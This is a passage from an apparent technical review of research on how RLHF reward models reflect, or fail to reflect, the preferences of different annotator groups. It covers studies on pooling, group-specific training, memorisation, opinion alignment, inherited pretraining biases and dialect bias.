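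The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features of the text, and one group that is uniquely distant from the rest. The printed formula may also be too strong, because the proof sketch squares the difference between the pooled reward and the group's own, which would seem to square $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$ as well. Even with the square, the gap would grow with the group's distinctiveness and shrink with its share. The proof establishes only that one reward can't suit every group perfectly, though Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It doesn't show that the loss is large, because $c$ can be very small if many of the model's features overlap.

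Their experiments are more concrete, though the annotators were simulated. In the first, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews from data in which 80% of the labels favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The resulting reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

Short, positive reviews would have suited everyone in this case, because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment. The pooled reward should also favour such reviews. If the majority's choices are random with respect to length, the shorter review wins 60% of comparisons and gets a bonus of about 0.41. By the same reasoning, the more positive review wins 90% and gets a bonus of about 2.20. A policy that can't move far from its starting model would therefore concentrate on sentiment. This is a plausible explanation for the long reviews, but the experiment doesn't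 separate it from other explanations.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different preferences, and the researchers varied how many annotators were in each group. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
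| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss came at the first step, when its share of the annotators fell to a third. The reward model then predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance, and it did worse than chance when the share was a tenth or less. As the majority grew beyond two-thirds of the annotators, accuracy on its preferences slipped slightly, from 72.8% to 71.6%. Real groups may differ less than these simulated ones, whose preferences the researchers wrote into GPT-4's instructions.

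### When pooling works

Unlike the people in the examples so far, annotators who disagree often want the same thing, and some of them make mistakes. Suppose one continuation adds up a bill correctly and the other doesn't, and 10% of the annotators in every group pick the wrong one. Then 90% of the pooled choices are correct, and the fitted reward gap is 2.20, the same as for each group separately. Pooling loses nothing here and gives the model more data.

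Averaging then removes errors effectively. If annotators independently pick the better continuation 75% of the time, a single label is wrong in a quarter of cases, but a majority vote of nine is wrong in only about 5%. A reward model gains in a similar way from many labels on similar prompts. This matters because many preference datasets have reported noise rates above 20%, according to Liu and colleagues, although some of that "noise" may be honest disagreement. In the opening example, by contrast, extra labels would only bring the pooled rate closer to 66%, which is neither group's view.

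Pooling can work even when people's tastes differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat each person's utility for a continuation as the average utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations for different continuations are independent and follow the same distribution, then under mild conditions the pooled reward ranks continuations by average utility. This would cover many small, unrelated differences in taste, but not the Pell Grant example, where one kind of content matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others.

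Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested how well a widely used reward model reflects the preferences of a population. They took 150 pairs from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would vote on each. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer and at 0.57 when several answers could be correct. Contested votes vary less, which can lower a correlation by itself, but the model's average error was also larger on the second kind of prompt, at 26 percentage points compared with 16.

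The test is small, and its benchmark is three people's guesses about other people's votes. But its results are consistent with the argument for pooling when quality is clear. They also suggest that quality is often unclear, since only 44 of the 150 pairs came from prompts with a single correct answer.

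## Does training on a different group's judgements give a different model?

A reward model trained on everyone's choices can serve a minority badly, but only if the minority's choices differ from the majority's. The direct test is to train a separate model on each group's judgements and compare the results. Ideally, both groups would judge the same continuations and supply the same number of labels. The experiment would also need a control, because models trained on two random samples from a single group would differ slightly too.

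*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to this design. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The replies answered prompts about gender, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". They came from a chat model with no safety filter, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality.

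### How far the ratings differed

The researchers report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds (the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite), not in average scores. If 30% of women agree that a reply is toxic, the odds are 0.43. The odds ratio for men was 0.82, which lowers the odds to 0.35, or a probability of 26%, four percentage points below the figure for women.

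These are all the differences that reached statistical significance:

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio for a higher rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
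| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

The gap between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness is 27.1%. The abstract gives 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity.

At least some of the groups probably used the scales differently. Ali and colleagues tested 70 such differences, so a few could have looked significant by luck, but the seven significant ones all had p-values of 0.01 or lower. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one result that strong in 70 tests.

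### Models trained on one group's ratings

The researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs for DPO training, with the better-rated reply as the chosen one. For toxicity, they compared women's ratings with men's. For emotional awareness, they compared liberals' ratings with conservatives', and White participants' ratings with Black participants'. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated the training on "uncensored" versions of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as yes or no for emotional awareness.

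Averaged over the seven models, training on liberals' ratings gave an awareness score 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings. Training on White participants' ratings gave an awareness score 0.046 higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Since the awareness score was yes or no, each of these differences means about five more "aware" replies per hundred. Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's.

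The awareness differences are large compared with the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was more than half that. The gender gap on toxicity was only about a seventh of the total reduction of 0.242.

The group differences didn't detectably carry over from one quality to the other. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings had similar awareness scores, and models trained on different groups' awareness ratings didn't clearly differ in toxicity. But training on everyone's toxicity ratings did raise awareness by 0.068, and training on awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.15. A small group difference might therefore carry over too, but be hard to detect with seven models.

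### Why stricter raters produced higher scores

Conservative and Black participants gave the replies higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. These results are compatible because the models learn from preference pairs, which stay the same if a group rates every reply higher by the same amount.

Being generous to only some replies does change the pairs. Suppose a strict rater gives a warm reply 4 out of 5 and a curt reply to the same prompt 2. Someone who is generous only to the curt reply might give both a 4, which leaves no pair to learn from. With the same number of ratings, a group with many such raters would supply less evidence about what makes a reply aware, and its model would improve less. The toxicity result fits this explanation too. Women were more likely to call a reply toxic, and the model trained on their ratings learned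 to avoid toxicity more.

Another possibility is that the groups disagreed about which replies were aware. If conservatives found the replies in the voice of a Republican voter more considerate than liberals did, a model trained on their ratings would write more replies like those, which GPT-4o-mini might not count as aware. Ali and colleagues had two experts check 50 replies, and they agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. This suggests that random mistakes were not a major problem, but the experts and GPT-4o-mini could share one group's idea of awareness. To find out whether the model trained on Black participants' ratings was less aware by those participants' own standard, the researchers would have to ask Black participants to judge it.

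### Group differences or different samples?

Each participant saw a random five of the 1,761 replies. Only 138 participants were Black, so each side of the comparison by race had at most 690 awareness ratings. Most of the replies in one group's data were probably missing from the other's, so the two models were trained on different texts as well as different people's ratings.

Using seven models doesn't solve this problem. Ali and colleagues describe one dataset for each group, and all seven models learned from these same datasets. If the White sample happened to include several people with unusual taste, all seven would reflect that taste. The small p-values are good evidence that the difference doesn't depend on the choice of model, but much weaker evidence that it would appear with new participants. Training on two random samples of White participants would have shown how large a difference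 can arise by chance.

Accidents of this kind are likely because people within each group disagreed a good deal. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. The groups also differed in other ways. A sample of Black participants may contain fewer Germans than a sample of White ones, for instance, and Ali and colleagues don't report matching the training data by country.

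### Does keeping disagreement help?

About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed on about 85% of them. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling this disagreement for toxicity. The label counts below are approximate, calculated from the number of replies and the rate of disagreement.

| Method | Labels | Change in toxicity after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
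| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies with full agreement | 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal, noting that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the method that kept every rating had three times as many labels, and the method that required full agreement had a twentieth as many. With so little data, almost any selection of replies might have had a weak effect.

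The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also left one label per reply and did nearly as well as keeping everything. Averaging uses every toxicity rating but removes the disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, the same as three ratings of 3. It seems to matter that every rating influences the label, whether or not the data preserves the disagreement.

Majority voting discards much of this information. With five possible ratings and about three raters, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Breaking a tie at random is the same as picking one person's rating, which would explain why the two methods had such similar results.

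A fairer test of disagreement would keep every rating for a random third of the replies. The dataset would then be about the size of the majority-vote dataset but would still include the raters' disagreements.

Ali and colleagues also merged the five points of the scale into two, dropping the neutral ratings, and the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. That change of 0.044 is slightly larger than the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Majority voting shrank the reduction by 0.084. For toxicity, then, the choice of how to process the labels mattered at least as much as the raters' gender.

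### Classifiers trained on different groups

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, ran an earlier experiment on content moderation judgements. They showed people two similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other, and guessed how the average American would answer. A thousand people each judged 20 pairs drawn from the 1,500 most contentious in an older dataset.

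People's answers varied with age, politics and education. For example, with other traits held constant, the odds of finding unequal treatment acceptable were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for graduates. Lerner and colleagues then used small language models to train classifiers, each on one group's labels, to predict whether a person would call unequal treatment unfair. They tested each classifier on labels from its own group and from the others, where guessing would score 50% in either case.

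If the groups had clearly different standards, each classifier should have done best at predicting its own group. There was no such pattern. Classifiers trained on Democrats' labels predicted Democrats correctly 57.7% of the time, and those trained on Republicans' labels did so 58.0% of the time. For race, training on White annotators' labels gave better predictions for both groups:

| Training labels | Accuracy on non-White annotators' labels | Accuracy on White annotators' labels |
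| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% |

The classifiers differed statistically. Their scores on a test set with labels from everyone depended on the gender, race and age of the annotators who labelled the training data. But a lower score can come from noisier or scarcer labels, so it isn't evidence of a different standard of fairness.

The classifiers showed no advantage on their own group's judgements, but this is also weak evidence. Lerner and colleagues had to train them on guesses about the average American, because the older data they added to get enough examples contained few personal opinions. A Democrat and a Republican who disagree about fairness may still make the same guess about the country as a whole.

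Lerner and colleagues also combined the classifiers trained on different groups into a committee, giving each an equal vote. For eight of the nine groups they examined, the committee did better than a single classifier trained on all the labels. Its accuracy on non-White annotators' labels, for example, was 60.5%, compared with 56.5% for the single classifier. Equal representation may have helped, but committees often outperform single models even when their members are trained on random portions of the data. Testing a committee of classifiers trained on random groups of annotators would have separated the two explanations.

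### Changing only the weight of each annotator

A newer experiment held the preference pairs fixed and changed how much each annotator counted. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs from PRISM, whose participants are not a representative sample of any country. They used sortition, a lottery for choosing citizens' assemblies in which every possible panel must meet quotas. The quotas matched the US adult population by ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

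They used the lottery in two ways. For one model, they drew a panel of 145 participants and trained only on the panel's judgements. For another, they kept all 1,394 participants but weighted each by the chance of being drawn. If that chance is $w_i$ for annotator $i$, and $L_i$ is the average DPO loss over that annotator's pairs, the weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_i w_i L_i.$$

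The weights add up to 145, the size of a panel. The weighted loss equals the average loss from training on one panel, taken over all the panels the lottery might draw. If the benefit comes from matching the population, the weighted model should therefore get roughly the same benefit as a model trained on a typical panel.

Sana and colleagues compared the models on 3,000 questions based on 75 principles, which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers. Against the unweighted model trained on everyone's judgements, the panel's model won 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted model won only 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

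The weighted comparison comes closest to changing only the annotators, because the prompts and continuations stay the same. But ordinary training counts every pair equally, whereas the weighted loss gives a person with two pairs as much influence as an equally weighted person with 50. Part of the small gain may therefore come from limiting the influence of prolific annotators rather than from the change in demographics.

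The panel's larger advantage is harder to attribute to representation. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so choosing different people also changed the topics. The researchers also gave every model the same number of training updates, so the model trained on the panel's 5,737 pairs went through its data about 20 times, while the model trained on the full pool of 57,750 pairs went through its data twice. A third model, trained on PRISM's own American sample of 230 people, made about 12 passes and ranked second, so the ranking matches the number of passes.

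Sana and colleagues checked whether the panel's model won only because it changed more during training. When they trained it and the American sample's model for fewer steps, so that both changed about as much as the others, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. This makes extra training a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the quotas mattered. None of the five main models was trained on judgements from 145 people chosen at random, and the researchers drew only one panel.

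### Annotators whose choices a reward model memorises

A reward model trained on everybody's judgements can also treat groups differently, by learning a general rule from some people's choices and memorising other people's. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for this in PRISM and in the English part of Community Alignment, which covers India and the United States. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the annotators. Each annotator was included in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five.

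For each preference pair, they measured *counterfactual memorisation*, which is how much a model's prediction improves when the pair is in its training data:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l)\,\big|\,\text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l)\,\big|\,\text{pair held out}\big].$$

Here $P(y_w \succ y_l)$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose the 20 models trained on a pair assign that choice a probability of 0.9 on average. If the five models not trained on the pair average 0.85, memorisation is 0.05, because the choice can be predicted from other people's choices. If those five average 0.4, memorisation is 0.5, and models get the pair right only if they have seen it.

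The researchers then tested which features of the pairs, replies and annotators predicted memorisation. In Community Alignment, annotator features were the second most important kind. Most of their importance came from annotators with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models predicted these annotators' choices much worse when they weren't in the training data.

The models may have had trouble predicting less educated people's choices for reasons other than a difference in values. Nearly all the people in this group joined in a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues organised specifically to find less educated participants, so anything that differed between the waves would look like an effect of education. The later recruits might have come through another channel, had different instructions, or taken more or less care, and any of these could make their choices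 harder to predict. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics between this group and the others, which rules out two simple explanations but not the rest.

High memorisation could result from random clicking. If someone chooses at random, a model that hasn't seen their choices will be right half the time, but a model trained on those choices can still memorise them. Someone with firm but unusual preferences would also be hard to predict from other people's choices. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would help distinguish random clicking from unusual preferences. Separating the effect of education from that of recruitment would require judgements from less educated people recruited in the first wave, or better-educated people recruited in the second.

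In PRISM, information about annotators was only modestly useful for predicting which choices the reward models memorised. The most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written the replies. The reward models had learned to favour the style of language models that people generally liked, so they had to memorise the cases in which someone preferred a reply from a less popular one. They also had to memorise cases in which people chose the shorter or simpler reply. A reward model could therefore memorise the choices of a group that prefers brief answers, even if those choices are perfectly consistent.

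The reward models did only moderately well on pairs with replies about politically charged subjects, whether or not they had trained on such pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the preferred reply on these subjects depends on the user's position. One would expect moderate performance if similar prompts came with conflicting choices.

These results are associations, and the researchers don't claim that any feature caused the memorisation. To study memorisation, they trained the reward models for three passes through the data, though accuracy on new pairs was best after one. Developers who stop earlier would probably see less memorisation. The main models had only a billion parameters, but models with three billion showed much the same pattern.

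If a developer recruits annotators from an under-represented group late in a project, the reward model may memorise those annotators' choices but still predict other members of the group poorly. Results on the training data would hide this failure. To detect it, the developer would have to keep some of the new annotators out of training entirely and test the model on their choices.

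## Whose views do finished reward models favour, and is that the annotators' doing?

Training a separate model on each group's judgements, as Ali and colleagues did, requires records of who made each judgement. Developers who download a finished reward model rarely have such records, but they can give the model survey questions that different groups have already answered and check whose answers it scores highly. If the model favours one group's answers, that alone does not show that the annotators belonged to that group or shared its views, because a reward model's scores also depend on the language model it started from and on the texts in its training data.

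### Turning rewards into opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models in this way: three from the OpenAssistant project, plus Beaver, LLMBlender, Starling and Ultra. Elle used 493 questions from OpinionQA, with answers from people in 60 overlapping groups. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Elle also converted PRISM's conversations into multiple-choice questions.

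The reward model received a question, the list of possible answers, and one of those answers as the reply. It returned a score, and Elle repeated this for every answer. The scores $r(q,c)$ for each answer $c$ to question $q$ then became probabilities:

$$D_M(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues used the same rule for a choice among four continuations.

Elle then compared the model's probabilities with the proportion of each group that had chosen each answer. The alignment between two sets of proportions is

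$$A(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{d\big(D_1(q), D_2(q)\big)}{d_{\max}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $d$ is a distance and $d_{\max}$ is the largest value it can take. A perfect match scores 1. When the answers have a natural order, the distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far. Suppose four answers run from "very good" to "very bad". A group splits evenly between the first two, and the model puts all its probability on the first. Half of that probability has to move one step, out of a possible three, so the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. For PRISM, where the answers have no order, Elle used another standard measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

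Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models, and alignment depended much more on the reward model than on the group. But on OpinionQA, the seven models tended to rank the groups similarly. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well, but were worse at matching some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

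The models' rankings of groups were less alike for region and education than for income and political party. The rank correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.45 for regions and 0.42 for levels of education. The result about less educated Southerners therefore averages over models that differed a good deal on region and education.

The models also differed in how they handled stereotypes. In one test, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. On questions like this, Beaver never scored "not enough information" highest, whereas the Pythia models tended to favour that answer. Elle also told the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, but this didn't reliably bring their scores closer to that group's answers.

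### How much depends on the method

The formula for turning rewards into probabilities is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, which varies widely between models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured the scale for ten other open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Across all the one-token answers they compared, the models' average scores ranged from about −30 to 17, and their variances from less than 0.001 to 12. Elle's probabilities depend heavily on the spread of the scores but not on their average.

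Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the public choose the four answers to a question. The table compares three imaginary reward models, using the distance for ordered answers.

| Reward model | Rewards for the four answers | Probabilities | Alignment with the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same order as the public, large gaps | 9, 6, 3, 0 | 95%, 5%, 0%, 0% | 0.68 |
| Same order as the public, moderate gaps | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.84 |
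| Opposite order, tiny gaps | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | about 25% each | 0.83 |

The model that ranks the answers in the opposite order gets a much better alignment score than the one that ranks them in the right order with large gaps. Its nearly equal probabilities are closer to the views of a divided public than the other model's near certainty is. A high alignment score can therefore mean that a reward model hardly distinguishes between the answers.

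Elle puts more weight on how the groups rank within each model, but the spread of the rewards can also affect this ranking. If one group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80–20, a model with tiny reward gaps will match the evenly divided group better, whichever answer it scores higher. Groups whose members disagree among themselves may then look well represented. This may partly explain why people with extreme political views ranked low, but Elle didn't test it. A test could rescale each model's rewards until their probabilities were about equally spread, then rank the groups again.

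The multiple-choice format is another limitation. People normally train reward models on full replies to users, and an annotator might prefer a balanced answer, or no opinion at all, to a flat "A very good thing". Elle left out the option of refusing to answer. Elle varied the wording and layout of one of the 493 questions, about whether machines will take over the respondent's job, and detected no change in how the models ranked the answers. But the alignment score also depends on the size of the rewards, and the other questions weren't tested this way. The seven models are also old by current standards, since Elle ran them all in 2024.

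### Why tuned language models looked more liberal

Santurkar and colleagues had asked the same kind of question about language models themselves. They gave 1,498 survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and measured each model's answers by the probability it assigned to each answer's letter. The base models, which were not trained on human feedback, gave answers closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate politics. The answers from OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people.

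The table shows alignment for one of OpenAI's base models and its most recent tuned model in the study.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
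| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched all of these groups less well than the base model did, but its match with liberals fell the least, so it ended up closest to them. On religion, however, it was closer to conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues found that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas even liberals disagree among themselves.

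These results can be consistent with Elle's, because training a policy can magnify small differences in reward. Suppose a reward model scores a liberal answer 0.2 higher than a conservative one. Elle's method converts these scores to probabilities of 55% and 45%, which resemble the answers of a divided group. But if a developer trains a policy on the same reward with $\beta = 0.1$, and the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the best policy gives the liberal answer 88% of the time. The same reward could therefore look moderate in Elle's test and strongly liberal in Santurkar and colleagues'.

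The training data also differed. OpenAI's models learned from the company's private data, whereas Elle tested reward models from several open projects. Tuning on human feedback didn't always have the same effect either, since AI21's tuned model had much the same profile as the base models.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled InstructGPT's young, well-educated contractors. But they declined to conclude that the contractors' views were the cause, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or annotators behind its commercial models. The inference is also doubtful because few of the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were American, so the opinions of educated Americans are a poor guide to what most of them thought. Tuned models represented people over 65 and regular churchgoers poorly, but the base models did too, so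 this is weak evidence that too few people from these groups worked as annotators.

The same inference would be even stranger for Elle's reward models, because nothing known about their annotators suggests they were mostly Southerners without degrees, and Starling's training comparisons came from an AI labeller.

### What the starting model contributes

Christian, Kirk and colleagues found an early sign that a reward model's values depend on the language model it started from. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" as a prompt and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Those vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored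 "freedom" highest.

The evidence for a general pattern was weak at that stage. Reward models with the same base model tended to rank words similarly, but most of the similarity was associated with the models' performance on RewardBench. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated further in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question and a dictionary compiled by psychologists. The dictionary distinguishes words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family").

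Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based ones did. When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate and relative, as the ten highest-scoring answers from the Llama-based models still contained more communion words than agency words on average (3.7 versus 2.3). The top ten from the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

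The researchers found the same difference in the language models from which the reward models had started. As in DPO, the ratio between two language models' probabilities can serve as a reward. If $p$ is the probability that Gemma assigns to a word and $q$ is the probability that Llama assigns to it, they scored each word by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The score is positive for words that Llama is more likely to use than Gemma. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ stops words that neither model would produce from dominating the result. When the researchers compared a small version of each model, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, and "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time.

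These language models already had some training in following instructions, which may have included feedback from earlier annotators at Meta and Google. But versions with only pretraining showed the same difference between agency and communion, so it probably arose during pretraining.

### Identical annotators, different rewards

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues themselves trained. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and gave both the same preference pairs and training settings, so the annotators couldn't have caused any difference between the finished reward models.

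When trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork data, the Gemma and Llama versions differed most at the start. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training, as scores rose for agency words in the Gemma version and for communion words in the Llama version. It then stayed much the same.

The researchers then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, using another collection, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap with the others had not closed after 100,000 pairs.

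The gap between two reward models from another developer remained after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings as well. A large dataset therefore isn't always enough to close the gap, though ordinary training on the same number of pairs might have closed it.

Preference data may leave these leanings in place because it rarely covers them. The Bradley–Terry loss changes scores only to separate the continuations in the training pairs. Few of those pairs are likely to compare "Freedom" with "Love", so the scores of these words depend largely on how the reward model generalises from other texts. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which might make inherited leanings last longer. The researchers didn't compare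 this method with full training.

The experiment shows that identical annotations can produce reward models with different values, so someone who finds such a value in one reward model can't attribute it to the annotators without checking the starting model. One-word answers are an unusual test, though, and a modest difference in how a model scores them may matter little in replies of several paragraphs.

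### When good choices teach a bad lesson

A reward model can also acquire a bias from reasonable choices. Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared their ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 topics. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, but the difference is very large.

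Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe texts, which annotators reject. Annotators are right to reject a racist reply, but a reward model trained on their choices can still learn to penalise the group's name. Suppose a training set has 100 pairs in which only one continuation mentions a particular group, and in 80 of them the annotator rejected that continuation because it was abusive. If the reward model scores these continuations only by whether they mention the group, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the name a penalty of ln(80/20), or 1.39. A model that could detect the abuse could penalise that instead. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine the training pairs to test it.

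In this case, the selection of texts would be at fault. Different annotators wouldn't correct the problem, because any decent annotator would reject the same abusive replies. Adding pairs in which good continuations mention the group might correct it.

### Political lean and dialect

Researchers have found political and linguistic biases whose origin is similarly uncertain. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and these tended to lean left. Existing open reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further left.

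When a reward model leans politically even though its training data is supposed to separate truth from falsehood, the lean could come from the choice of statements in the datasets, from the starting model, or from a real association between some true claims and one side's positions. The annotators' political taste is not the obvious explanation. If larger and smaller models learned from the same labels, the annotators also can't explain why the lean differs with model size. Christian and colleagues note that Fulay and colleagues left the source of the bias open.

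*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models handle matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Some of the texts were machine translations and others were written by people. The models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for the African American Language texts, and often scored them lower than the mainstream versions.

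Annotators who regard African American Language as incorrect could produce this result, but so could a starting model trained on little of it, or a dataset that contained almost none. The drop in accuracy is evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. The reward models matched human preferences less closely when the text was in the dialect, so they were not just reproducing the preferences of the people in the test. The annotators behind the training data may still have judged differently from those people.

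### The case of "delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a model's habit to its annotators concerns the word "delve", which became much more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2024 article about outsourced work in Africa, Alex Hern suggested that the word might come from the English of the people who gave the feedback, for example in Nigeria, where it is supposedly more common.

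Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested several possible explanations. To identify the words to be explained, they first searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more frequent between 2020 and 2024 with no obvious cause, such as a new disease. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite about 10,000 abstracts from 2020, and kept the words that were more common in its versions than in the originals. This left 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and several forms of "delve". "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

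To test the regional explanation, they searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different varieties of the language, and found no evidence that the 21 words were especially common in any variety. This is only weak evidence against Hern's suggestion, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts. If it is about as rare in ordinary English, the corpus would contain only about three examples from a variety whose speakers used it five times as often, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

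They also compared a base version of Llama 2 with a chat version whose further training included RLHF. They measured how unpredictable the original abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were to each model.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

Higher numbers mean the text was less predictable. Both kinds of text were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's versions were clearly more predictable to the chat model. The further training therefore shifted Llama towards this style. But that training included example replies as well as human choices, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The rewrites also differed from the originals in many ways besides the 21 words.

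This distinction matters for the claim about regional English. If annotators wrote "delve" in example replies, the model could have copied the word without being rewarded for it. Annotators could also have chosen replies containing the word without using it themselves.

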